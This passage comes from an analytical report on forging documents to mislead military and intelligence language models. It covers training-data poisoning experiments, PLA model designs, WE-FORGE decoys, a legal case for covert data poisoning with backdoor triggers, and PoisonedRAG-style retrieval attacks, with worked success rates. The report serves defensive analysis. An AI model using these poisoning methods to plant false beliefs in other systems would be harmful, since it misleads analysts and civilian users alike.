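The experiment gives little reason to remove fact-checks from a corpus. Its labelled documents told the false story throughout and had only a warning at the top. A fact-check that prints a whole forgery, as Lead Stories did with the British deployment letter, can resemble them, but it normally also explains what is true and why. The experiment does suggest that adding "disputed" or "false" above an otherwise unchanged forgery will not stop a model from learning its claims.

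### Three military claims

None of these experiments used military documents, so applying their results to defence is inference. Three invented claims illustrate how much the outcome could depend on the subject. They involve the M1A2 Abrams, which is a real American tank with a crew of four, and patrol boats and a radar that are imaginary.

| False claim | What genuine text would contradict it | Likely effect of thousands of false documents |
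| --- | --- | --- |
| A navy's diesel patrol boats can cross an ocean without fuel | Basic physics and engineering | Some false answers, but the model recognises the error when it compares both versions |
| The M1A2 Abrams has a crew of three | A great many pages about the tank | Strong in fine-tuning, probably weak in a web corpus |
| A little-known coastal radar takes two hours to restart after a power cut | Perhaps nothing | Strong, and hard to reverse by questioning the model |

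The patrol-boat claim resembles the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model might use the patrol-boat claim to calculate how far the boats can travel, then reject it when a user asks whether a diesel engine can run without fuel. Of the three claims, it is also the only one for which a warning label would probably weaken the model's belief.

The effect of false documents about the Abrams depends heavily on the stage of training. Genuine pages about the tank would dilute them in a web corpus, but 2,000 false documents might outnumber everything else about it in a fine-tuning set. The model's earlier knowledge might also not keep it from accepting a crew of three, which is plausible because many other tanks have a crew that size. Anyone who doubted the model's answer could still check it in minutes.

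The radar claim is the most worrying for an analyst. Like a claim about an event after the end of training, it contradicts nothing the model has learned, so a model asked to reconsider it would have no conflicting knowledge to draw on. If no genuine page mentions restart times, the false pages would be the only source in the corpus. But 2,000 pages about an obscure radar would look odd to anyone who searched for it, whereas the same number about the Abrams would not.

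Even 500 documents were usually too few to implant a fact in Slocum and colleagues' concentrated training, so a single forged page about the radar would probably have little effect on a model's weights. The page could still affect a model's answer if a retrieval system found it.

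## Chinese military intelligence models and false documents made to mislead them

Chinese military researchers have designed intelligence models that both train on documents and look them up, so a forged page about a radar could reach a model either way. Some of these researchers worry that rivals will write fake technical documents to mislead them. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025) describes both the models and the worry, drawing on articles, patents, purchasing records and sales material from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and Chinese defence companies. Haver works for Recorded Future, which sells information about security threats.

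### A military model built on Llama

In June 2024 researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described a model for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from publicly available material. They built it on a version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion weights. They thought general-purpose models made up too much information to be used without changes, and claimed that their specialised version could support intelligence analysis, planning, training simulations and command decisions. Haver did not test such claims, and warns that people who develop or sell these tools have a reason to exaggerate.

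The academy could choose the documents for its own stage of training, but not the web pages Meta had used for pretraining. If Llama had already learned something false about a Western weapon, the Chinese researchers' model started with that error.

The academy described another system in a December 2024 patent application, which would turn English-language websites into short news briefs in Chinese. A false story on one of those sites could reach an analyst as a neat Chinese brief, without the odd phrasing or page design that might have shown it was false.

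### The ordnance academy's patent

The most detailed design comes from the Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China, part of the state-owned arms manufacturer Norinco. The academy applied for a patent on it in October 2024 and received the patent in May 2025. The design starts with a military model based on ChatGLM, an open family of models from the company Zhipu and Tsinghua University.

The academy would first collect five kinds of intelligence: public material, reports from human sources such as spies, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical data on weapons. It would then organise each kind in a suitable structure, such as a network of people, organisations, places and events for public text, or a library of what each system can do for weapons data. The academy would use these structures to build nine data sets, including one of intelligence reports and one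 of guidelines on tactics and strategy.

The nine data sets supply two further collections. One is a store of intelligence that the system updates in real time and retrieves from when it prepares the model's input. The other is a set of instructions used to fine-tune the model, which military specialists filter, check and add to. The fine-tuning method changes only a small part of the model's weights, so it takes little enough computation to repeat as the set changes.

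Users would then work from prepared prompts, each with a role, an instruction, context, input data and a description of the output. The prompt for finding information requires a report with data sources and timestamps, and the prompt for processing information includes the credibility of sources in its context. The designers therefore planned to keep some record of where information came from, which ordinary pretraining discards.

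A forged radar manual would probably be harder to plant in the fine-tuning set than in the live store. Specialists check the fine-tuning set, and Slocum and colleagues' experiments suggest that teaching a model a false fact takes thousands of documents. Haver describes no similar check on the live store, where a single document could affect an answer. The system might detect the forgery, but only if somebody had intercepted signals from the real radar and the system compared them with the manual. A false range could also be copied into the weapons library, where it would look like any other entry.

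A patent does not prove that anyone built the system. The design also depends on secret material that may be hard to get. In 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Science complained that they had too little text to train intelligence models and that using state secrets for this was difficult.

### From patents to purchases

Purchasing records are better evidence of what the PLA wants, though they rarely show how it uses what it buys. Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in military and defence-industry records, mostly from late 2023 onwards. Only three were likely attempts to buy it for intelligence work, and another fifteen were possible attempts. In one of the three, in April 2025, the buyer wanted a model that would analyse news and social media, answer questions and write reports.

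TRS, a Chinese data company, said customers for its open-source intelligence model included two PLA universities. Its open-source intelligence business earned about $3.4 million in total in 2024, which does not suggest use on a huge scale. Another company, DataExa, says its Tianji model can check whether intelligence is authentic, but Haver reports no test of this.

China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* repeats more of DataExa's claims. One is that a PLA command centre used Tianji to speed up the sequence from threat assessment to damage assessment after an attack, which then took eight seconds. The newsletter also gives sample questions, such as which radars the aircraft carrier USS George Washington has. The ship is so famous that genuine text about it would dilute any planted pages, as with the Abrams tank.

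Later reports describe wider interest in these models. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which show what the PLA hoped to buy. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon told Congress in December 2025 that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones during 2024.

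A November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives lists more recent purchase notices, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). In one, the Chinese military sought DeepSeek to support attack exercises on a military training network. Another document, issued in May, named four families of Chinese models and required them to run entirely on an internal network without internet access. The committees reported no case of the military using DeepSeek in a real operation.

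Keeping a model off the internet stops it from fetching a forged web page when an analyst asks a question. It does not remove false claims the model learned in pretraining, and staff could still copy a forgery onto the network along with other documents.

Some Chinese military researchers also train models on the output of American ones, a method called distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that the method was common, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). In one case, members of a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. Any mistakes in those summaries became training data for the Chinese model. A false statement about a weapon could pass from one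 model to another in the same way.

### The same fear on both sides

In November 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Science who worked on science and technology intelligence, which follows other countries' weapons research, published an article about generative AI. They warned that technological competitors could use it to produce fake technical documents and deepfakes that would mislead this work. The researchers also thought that generative AI dealt poorly with uncertain and biased information.

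They still wanted to use it, but recommended introducing it gradually, combining human and AI work so that people could check the results, and developing ways to trace AI-generated content and test its reliability. A year later, researchers at a Chinese police university warned that "false information pollution" could disrupt open-source intelligence.

Technical intelligence is a good target for this kind of deception. The real documents about a new weapon are usually secret, so there may be little public text to contradict a convincing fake. An analyst who expects gaps and odd terminology in a stolen or leaked manual may also forgive errors that would look suspicious in a published one.

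Haver advises Western intelligence agencies to prepare for China to use the same tactic, partly because Chinese writers fear it themselves. Haver also points out that China has acted to limit foreign open-source intelligence work and that its influence networks have used generative AI. The ordnance academy has patented a way to use Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to influence an adversary's decisions.

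None of this evidence includes a fake technical document that China made for Western analysts. People often fear attacks they have no plans to carry out, so the Chinese warnings are weak evidence of Chinese intentions. The preparations Haver recommends are still sensible, because generative AI has made such documents easy to produce.

Political pressure could make some forgeries easier to believe. Haver notes that China's intelligence services reportedly tend to assume the worst of foreign actors, and that a model trained on biased analysis is likely to repeat the bias. A forged plan for an attack on China might therefore get less scrutiny than a forged plan for a withdrawal.

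### How Dartmouth's decoys work

Well before this exchange of warnings, American researchers had built software to write fake technical documents for organisations that hackers had already broken into. *FORGE* (Chakraborty, Jajodia and colleagues, 2019) proposed storing many fake versions of each technical document beside the real one, so that a thief would have to work out which to believe. FORGE needed an ontology, a structured guide to the concepts in a field, and many specialised fields had none.

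Abdibayev, Chen and colleagues removed that requirement in a successor called WE-FORGE, described in *Using Word Embeddings to Deter Intellectual Property Theft* (2021). The US Office of Naval Research partly funded the work. Dartmouth's *Cybersecurity Researchers Build a Better ‘Canary Trap’* (2021) gives drug designs and military technology as examples of what the system could protect.

WE-FORGE starts with a large collection of documents from the same field, such as 10,000 computer science patents. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar uses get similar numbers, and the software sorts them into 1,000 groups. Any word in a group is a possible replacement for the others. In an invented example, the original recipe for a hull coating lists copper, one fake lists zinc and another lists tin.

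The software considers only nouns, because they carry most of the technical content. It scores a noun as more important if the word is common in the document but rare elsewhere, and divides the nouns into 20 bands by score. In the tests, it changed only words in bands 14 to 19. Words in the lower bands mattered too little, and changing words in the top band would have made a fake easier to spot.

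It then chooses which words to replace in each fake by solving this problem:

minimise Σ (distance × importance) − λ × (differences between fakes)

The sum covers every word replaced in every fake. A word's distance is the average distance between its embedding and those of its possible replacements, so a low total keeps the fakes believable. The second part rewards fakes that change different words from one another, and λ sets its weight. The first part alone would be lowest if no words were changed, so each fake must also replace at least four concepts and differ from the original by a minimum total distance.

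The more successful of the software's two versions picks the replacement at random from the word's group, which makes the substitutions harder to work out. The document's author can reject a poor suggestion or type in a better one. Every copy of the document, real or fake, also contains a hidden code, and a legitimate user can identify the genuine one with a private key.

### How readers did against the fakes

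Abdibayev and colleagues tested the system on ten computer science patents and ten chemistry patents. For each patent, readers saw the original and twelve fakes, then ranked the three they thought most likely to be real. Some of the chemistry fakes came from the older FORGE system. Ten online workers judged the patents in each subject, and ten graduate students also judged the computer science patents. The highest-scoring online workers earned a bonus.

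The paper gives the chemistry choices as shares of all three picks together, so the table multiplies them by three to make them comparable.

| Readers | Picked the real document first | Had it among their three picks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing at random | 8% | 23% |
| Online workers, computer science | 23% | 44% |
| Graduate students, computer science | 31% | 52% |
| Online workers, chemistry | 12% | 34% |

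Readers' first choice was wrong most of the time, even among graduate students in the field. But the students' first choice was right four times as often as a guess would be, and their three picks included the real document about half the time. Readers spent only about a minute on each document, while an intelligence agency could spend weeks on an important design, ask a specialist or try to build part of it.

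No chemists took part, so the low chemistry scores may partly reflect the workers' limited knowledge of chemistry. The tests also predate today's language models, which could read all thirteen versions in moments and might detect a material unsuited to its purpose.

A thief who picks the right document may still doubt it, and the researchers count that doubt as a success. Readers rated their confidence at about 3 out of 5. V. S. Subrahmanian, who led the Dartmouth team, told Scientific American that the aim was to "make it harder".

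WE-FORGE changes only text, so a diagram or table could still contain the original term and expose a fake. A training pipeline that drops images would remove any such clue in a diagram. Later systems choose their changes differently. *Controllable Fake Document Infilling for Cyber Deception* (2022) describes a system that blanks out parts of a document and has a model fill the gaps. In *A Psycholinguistics-Inspired Method to Counter IP Theft using Fake Documents*, Denisenko, Zhang and colleagues use surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is in its context, to choose their changes.

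Decoys that confuse a thief may not be good at teaching a model something false. If a rival trained a model on all thirteen versions, the random replacements would conflict with one another. Experiments by Krestnikov and by Slocum and colleagues suggest that models learn consistent errors more easily, so someone who wanted a model to believe a particular false radar range would do better with many documents that all gave the same figure.

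However, deduplication could make the decoys effective. If the software treated the thirteen versions as near-duplicates and kept one at random, it would have a twelve in thirteen chance of keeping a fake.

### Why the route matters

A thief who takes WE-FORGE decoys from a company's server has little reason to question their origin, because they are stored with the real document, but someone who plants a false document elsewhere has to give it a believable history.

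In Operation Mincemeat, a famous example from 1943, British intelligence officers planted false papers on a corpse to make Germany prepare for an assault on Greece when the Allies intended to invade Sicily, according to Dartmouth. They dressed the body as a Royal Marines officer, and a submarine released it off the Spanish coast near Huelva, as if the man had died in an air crash at sea. Spain was neutral, but Germany had agents and sympathetic officials there. Spanish officials let the Germans copy the papers before returning them to the British.

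The crash explained why secret letters had left British hands. The Germans also had to obtain the letters through their own contacts, so the letters looked like a lucky find. Britain strengthened this impression by urgently asking for the officer's case. If a stranger had handed the same letters to a German embassy, the Germans would first have asked why he was doing it.

A technical manual on an anonymous web page raises that question too. Teixeira's photographs took a more convincing route, because they appeared in a small gaming community before they reached the news, though nobody planned it that way. A forger could imitate this by letting a hacker steal a false document or by putting it on a leak site that also carries genuine files.

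Slocum and colleagues found that a language model learned a false claim about equally well whichever source was named for it. How a document is obtained still matters because people and filters decide which documents the model is trained on. In the ordnance academy's design, the specialists who check the fine-tuning set would probably trust a manual supplied by a spy more than one copied from a blog, so they could approve the spy's manual even if it were false.

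### A proposal for covert data poisoning

In June 2025 Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* that the United States should go beyond decoys and secretly corrupt the data that rivals such as China and Russia use to train military AI. The institute is a centre for the law of armed conflict at the US Military Academy at West Point, and the article gives his own views, not the Army's. Most of his examples involve image recognition, such as a drone that mistakes American vehicles for something else. The same legal argument could also cover false documents meant to mislead an intelligence model.

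Conti relies mainly on Title 50 of the United States Code, which covers war and national defence. It defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while the government hides its role. The president must approve a covert action in a formal finding and notify Congress. Conti thinks data poisoning qualifies as covert action and could begin in peacetime, with intelligence agencies in charge and the Defense Department providing technical help. He cites the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a precedent for such cooperation.

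He also cites a Defense Department manual on intelligence activities, although he acknowledges that it does not define particular cyber techniques. The manual is weaker support, because permission to access and study foreign military technology is not obviously permission to corrupt it. The covert-action law fits better, but it forbids covert action intended to influence American public opinion or media, a limit that matters for text on the web. Because the rule depends on intent, an agency that planted a false document for Chinese readers might not break it if an American newspaper quoted the document, even though that result would be easy to foresee.

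The law of armed conflict does not bind peacetime operations of this kind, but Conti recommends following three of its principles. Distinction would mean targeting military systems and avoiding those that serve civilians. Proportionality would mean limiting the risk of civilian harm, for example with a backdoor that works only in defined military situations. Necessity would require a concrete military advantage. On this point, he claims only that corrupted data may make errors more likely.

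Conti accepts several of the objections. Rivals could retaliate in kind, and he considers the United States especially vulnerable because its military systems rely on open, commercial and foreign data. A rival might also keep using a damaged system and blame the United States if it killed civilians. He concedes that poisoning could reduce trust in AI worldwide, but he thinks protecting American forces justifies it.

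### Other readers of the same web

Conti's principle of distinction is hard to apply to false documents on the open web. Suppose an agency published 5,000 pages that gave the wrong range for an American radar. If Common Crawl collected them, a developer in Seoul or California could train a model on the same pages as one in Beijing.

Chinese military models also share much of their pretraining with civilian ones. The PLA has shown interest in Llama, ChatGLM, Qwen and DeepSeek, all of which the public can download. According to IANS, Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support. False text in a future Qwen model's pretraining data would reach Airbnb's version as well as any military one. A wrong radar range would hardly matter to Airbnb's customers, but a false claim about how a missile fuel burns could endanger a firefighter who asked a chatbot about it.

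Distillation means training one model on another's answers. If Chinese military researchers do this with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, a false claim can reach them by that route only after an American model has learned it or fetched it from the web. Americans who use that model, possibly including Pentagon staff, would then receive the claim too.

A hidden trigger would limit when the damage appeared, but any model trained on the poisoned text could still acquire the backdoor. Anyone who discovered the trigger could use it against American or allied systems. Conti thinks an engineer inside the rival's own programme would have the best chance of success, although he also rates this option as the most difficult and dangerous. The false data would spread less widely this way, because data placed directly in a closed military data set would not reach the public web unless somebody copied it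 out.

An agency that did use the web could keep a list of its false documents and remove them from its own training data. But commercial developers and allied governments would also need the list, and anyone who obtained it could tell the false documents from the real ones. The list would also miss claims that news sites or other models had reworded. FORGE avoids part of this problem by hiding a code in each document, but only people with a key can use the code, and text extraction may remove it.

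Even a successful deception might produce the wrong decision. Conti hopes that unreliable AI will make a rival hesitate, but he also expects a greater risk of miscalculation. China: Technosphere instead suggests influencing Chinese military models to conclude that an invasion would make no sense. That would require the models to assess the opposing forces realistically. A model that underestimated an American radar's range could make a surprise attack look easier than it was.

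## American defence models that search and learn from documents

The Chinese ordnance academy's design would fine-tune a model on military documents and let it retrieve others when an analyst asks a question. American forces already use retrieval widely. As of late 2026, they use commercial models to read both unclassified and classified documents, but nobody has publicly confirmed that any language model in service was trained on classified ones.

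### Which models read which documents

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The Pentagon has cleared all three for unclassified material, including sensitive papers that it does not release to the public. The military version of ChatGPT is meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

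Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is used closer to the fighting. It combines intelligence with other data for commanders and speeds up target selection. Its users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran began, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. It has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems, according to Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Replacing them may leave fewer places where someone could notice that two records disagree.

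Other companies sell software that connects commercial models to an agency's own files. Ask Sage is one of the largest, with 14,000 teams at 27 government agencies, German wrote in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (2026).

| Product | Models | Documents it can read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GenAI.mil | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok | Unclassified files, including sensitive ones |
| Maven Smart System | ChatGPT and Grok, formerly Claude | Intelligence and operational data, including classified data |
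| Ask Sage | Several approved commercial models | A team's own restricted files |

Less is public about which models the CIA and the National Security Agency use for the analysis they have announced.

Reports conflict on even basic facts about these services. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that an official said on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them almost daily. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly figure higher than that total. Either one number must be out of date, or the officials were counting different things. A model that retrieved both reports would have two honest, reputable sources that can't both be right as they stand.

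### The change of suppliers

For a time, Anthropic's Claude was among the only language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that its uses there included analysing targets in Iran. Anthropic had refused to extend its contract unless it banned mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products. A federal judge ruled against the Pentagon in August, and a second case continued in another court.

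According to DefenseScoop (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight companies other than Anthropic to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved away from Anthropic. Maven had moved months earlier, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of September (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

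Changing the model also changes which false claims a tool may have learned from the public web. It does not protect against a forged report in the agency's own files, because the new model will read the same files. Michael wants several models available so that the military no longer depends on one. An analyst could then ask two models the same question and might catch an error that only one had learned. But their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because their developers probably collected many of the same web pages, and two models connected to one document store would read the same forgery.

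### Reading secrets and training on them

MIT Technology Review also reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. An unnamed defence official said this should make the models more accurate at some tasks. Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could then become part of a model's weights. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* says that models in classified settings had until then answered questions about such material without learning from it.

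Under the plan, an accredited data centre would hold a copy of the model and the classified data. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon would first test the models on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

Six months later, in September, James Mazol, a senior research official, said the department still could not use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. He was asking Congress to fund government-owned ones under a programme called AI Arsenal. His remarks suggest that large-scale training had not begun, though they don't rule out small training runs in an existing secure facility.

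Vincent's September report calls the versions of ChatGPT and Grok that joined GenAI.mil at the end of August "military-tuned" without explaining what the tuning changed. The term could mean fine-tuning on military documents, or only different instructions and safeguards. Contracts that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, provide for "iterative refinement" of models for intelligence analysis and other work. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on documents released after a lawsuit, adds that the companies could receive test data sets and briefings on missions and threats. Developers normally use such data sets to evaluate models rather than train them, so the contracts suggest but do not establish that any of the four companies trained on military reports.

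Most criticism of the training plan concerns secrecy. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that one model shared across the department could reveal secrets to staff without the right clearance, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. False documents would be a separate problem. An intelligence archive can include material that a rival deliberately let a spy obtain, as well as old assessments that later reports corrected. A model trained on the whole archive could learn the mistakes along with the corrections.

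### From the question to the answer

Retrieval software avoids much of the secrecy problem by keeping the documents outside the model. German explains how the software works using an imagined Iraq analyst who wants to know how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. Before she asks, a company such as Unstructured converts her agency's messy files into searchable text. The software stores this text in a vector database, which represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers. It then turns her question into numbers too, finds the passages closest to it and passes them to a commercial model on a secure server.

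The analyst's library contains only documents she is cleared to see. If she asks about spies in China without clearance for that subject, the system finds nothing. Restricting the library protects secrets, but it doesn't check whether the documents in it are true, and it can make a forgery harder to expose. If her library contains a false report and the correction is in one she cannot open, the model will find only the false report. In October the Pentagon began a pilot that will use AI to manage classification (Lawrence, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). Errors in that process could also hide corrections.

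A library can also mislead without any forgery. The released contract papers included a version of OpenAI's agreement with a clause requesting a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this version was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that the company rejected the clause. Nothing on the released papers marks them as drafts. A system that retrieved this authentic, officially released document might wrongly tell an analyst that the clause was in force.

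### Where a forged report could enter

Suppose a rival forges a report that gives a missile's range as 900 km, when the true range is 400 km. The forgery could reach an American analyst through the public data used to train the base model, the model's later training on military data, or the stored documents it searches.

| | Public corpus | Military training | Document store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
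| Who selects the documents | Commercial developer | Pentagon and its contractors | Agency staff and automatic feeds |
| False documents needed | Probably thousands | Probably thousands, or many repeats of fewer | One to five in experiments |
| Delay before it affects answers | Months | Until the next training run | Minutes or hours |
| Can the analyst open the forgery? | No | Not through the model | Yes, if the tool names its sources |
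| Remedy | Replace or retrain the model | Retrain on a corrected set | Delete the document |

The public corpus is the easiest of the three for an outsider to reach, because anyone can publish a web page. But the forger needs a great many pages, cannot be sure that a developer will collect them, and has to compete with any genuine text about the missile. The public corpus could also bring leaked documents, which remain officially classified, into a tool that holds no secret files.

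False text would make up a larger share of the data in military training, but Slocum and colleagues' experiments suggest that a forger would still need thousands of documents. A rival would be unlikely to get that many past the people who assemble a classified training set. A more likely danger is that staff would include one widely copied forgery many times, or that a model would write training exercises based on it.

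Poisoning the document store takes the least text, but the store is the best protected target. A forger can't upload a file directly to a secret network, but a forged document could arrive in public material that analysts copy onto it, or in reports from allied governments, contractors and human sources. Getting a forgery into GenAI.mil is easier still, because users can attach unclassified files they have just received by email.

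The routes can also reinforce one another. Hershkovitz warns that analysts and AI systems increasingly draw on the same public sources, such as Wikipedia, so both may rely on the same corrupted page. An analyst who got 900 km from a model and checked it on Wikipedia might mistake a second copy of the error for confirmation.

### How few documents can mislead a search

The best-known experiment on poisoned retrieval is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual technical name for this way of answering. The researchers chose a set of questions and a wrong answer to each, then added five short false texts per question to a large collection. For the attack to work, the search had to find the false texts and the model had to believe them:

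P(wrong answer) = P(false text retrieved) × P(model follows it, once retrieved)

They tested 100 questions on each of three collections. The table gives the results for PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, when the attackers had no access to the inner workings of the search software.

| Collection | Genuine texts | Chosen wrong answer given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% |
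| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% |

Five texts are about 0.0002 per cent of the smallest collection. The size of the collection offered little protection, because the software gave the model only the five best matches, and five well-matched false texts could take every place. When the software fetched more than five, the model also received some genuine texts and the attack succeeded less often.

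The experiment favoured the attackers because they knew the questions in advance and could add texts to the collection freely. Knowing the questions matters little for the missile, since any report about its range will resemble a question about its range. Being able to add texts freely matters a lot, because this is harder on a classified network. PaLM 2 is also several generations old. A current model that reasons at length may be less likely to accept a document that contradicts what it has learned, though it may have learned nothing about an obscure missile.

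Later work reduced the number of texts further. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that plants a single text per question, and reports higher success rates than the earlier attacks it was compared with. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence in which the model answers from each retrieved passage separately and software then combines the answers, so that one bad passage cannot influence how the model reads the others. The guarantee holds only if no more than a small number of the retrieved passages are false, a limit that forty copies of a forgery could easily exceed.

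### Forty copies of one missile report

Suppose a document store contains three sound reports that give the missile's range as 400 km. It also contains forty copies of the forgery, which different offices saved from different websites. An analyst asks for the missile's maximum range.

A common measure of similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, q for the question and d for the document:

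similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The result is 1 when the two point the same way, and lower when their meanings differ. The scores below are invented.

| Document | Range given | Similarity to the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound report A | 400 km | 0.88 |
| Forty copies of the forgery | 900 km | 0.86 each |
| Sound report B | 400 km | 0.81 |
| Sound report C | 400 km | 0.74 |

Report A is the best match, and the forty copies of the forgery rank together just below it because their texts are nearly identical. If the software passes five documents to the model, four are copies of the forgery, and if it passes ten, nine are. The software would have to pass 42 documents to include report B and 43 to include report C.

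These scores make the software more likely to pick a true document than it would be by chance. If it picked five of the 43 documents at random, the model would see only copies of the forgery 68 per cent of the time.

The model may then answer 900 km, since Schuster and colleagues found that repetition alone can outweigh a more trusted source. A cautious model might report a conflict, but it would still present it as four documents against one. Averaging would be no better, because the mean of all 43 figures is 865 km, which no document supports.

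Suppose the software instead groups documents by origin before it chooses five. The forty copies become one entry, so the model receives documents from all four origins. A good answer would then be that three reports put the range at 400 km, while one document, which the store holds in forty copies, puts it at 900 km.

Grouping doesn't settle which figure is right. The single document could describe a newer version of the missile, which an analyst would want to know about. The three sound reports may also be less independent than they look. If B and C both took their figure from A, each figure has only one origin, and the answer should present the evidence as evenly split. Software can easily group identical copies, but finding out that B relied on A requires a record of B's source for the figure.

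### How people treat a fluent wrong answer

An analyst could still catch the error by opening the sources. Experiments with other groups suggest that many would not, or that a persuasive explanation would outweigh their doubts.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 80 online workers judged whether factual claims were true. Some read an explanation by ChatGPT, and others read passages retrieved by a search. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and those with explanations worked faster. But when an explanation was wrong, people tended to follow it. Showing them arguments for both sides reduced this tendency, though it did not make them significantly more accurate than people who had only the retrieved passages.

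This supports giving an analyst the retrieved passages as well as the model's summary. In the missile example, however, most of those passages would be copies of the forgery, so she would also need to see that they share an origin.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a task closer to military work, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Many of GenAI.mil's users are new to such tools, so a brief training course might move some of them from distrust to excessive trust.

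Neither experiment tested professional intelligence analysts, who are trained to question sources. They may do better than online workers, but they also work under time pressure and cannot always ask a secret source to explain a number. At a defence conference in September, one official, who called the technology imperfect, told Vincent that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. Such a rule could help if staff use the model to check a finished draft for mistakes, but it could do harm if they read the model's summary first and it shapes what they look for afterwards.

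Hershkovitz recommends exercises in which analysts and decision-makers work with AI answers that are plausible but unreliable. Such an exercise could use the missile example by giving one group the five best matches and another the grouped sources, then counting how many people in each group report 900 km.

### No public case of a misled defence model

There is no publicly documented case of a planted document misleading a language model used by a defence or intelligence agency. None of Hershkovitz's four main examples of data poisoning is such a case. They are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, altered Wikipedia and image data, the Pravda network, and a study of a model that recommends doses of the drug warfarin. The closest real-world evidence is that public chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims about the war in Ukraine.

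The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Agencies would have good reason to keep such an error secret, and a successful forger would gain nothing by announcing it. The published contracts would not reveal it either, because the government blacked out many passages, including the whole section on system oversight in OpenAI's February 2026 amendment.

Investigators inside an agency might also struggle to trace the error. German writes that secure retrieval systems often erase questions and answers at the end of a session so that no secrets remain. Unless the agency keeps a protected log, nobody could later find out which documents the model had retrieved before it gave the wrong range.

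Outsiders may soon know even less. On 13 November the Pentagon changed the name of its AI office, which supports Maven, to the Super Intelligence Office and moved the office's public material to a new website, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reports that experts have since urged the office to publish as much about its work as it did under its old name.

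## How well detection and provenance checks would have worked in these cases

Several checks could stop a forged report that gives a missile's range as 900 km before an analyst reads the figure. If the body named on the report signs everything it issues, a missing signature may expose the forgery. Developers and agencies can screen the documents they collect, and developers can try to make training less sensitive to false ones. If these defences fail, someone has to repair the model. Researchers have measured many of these defences, but mostly on diplomatic cables, program code and artificial test data, so applying their results to the Discord slide or the DRDO files takes judgement.

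### What a signature proves

Software signs a file by computing a short code from its contents, called a fingerprint, and combining it with a secret key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. If someone else changes 25 patrol boats to 40 in a signed memo, the check fails.

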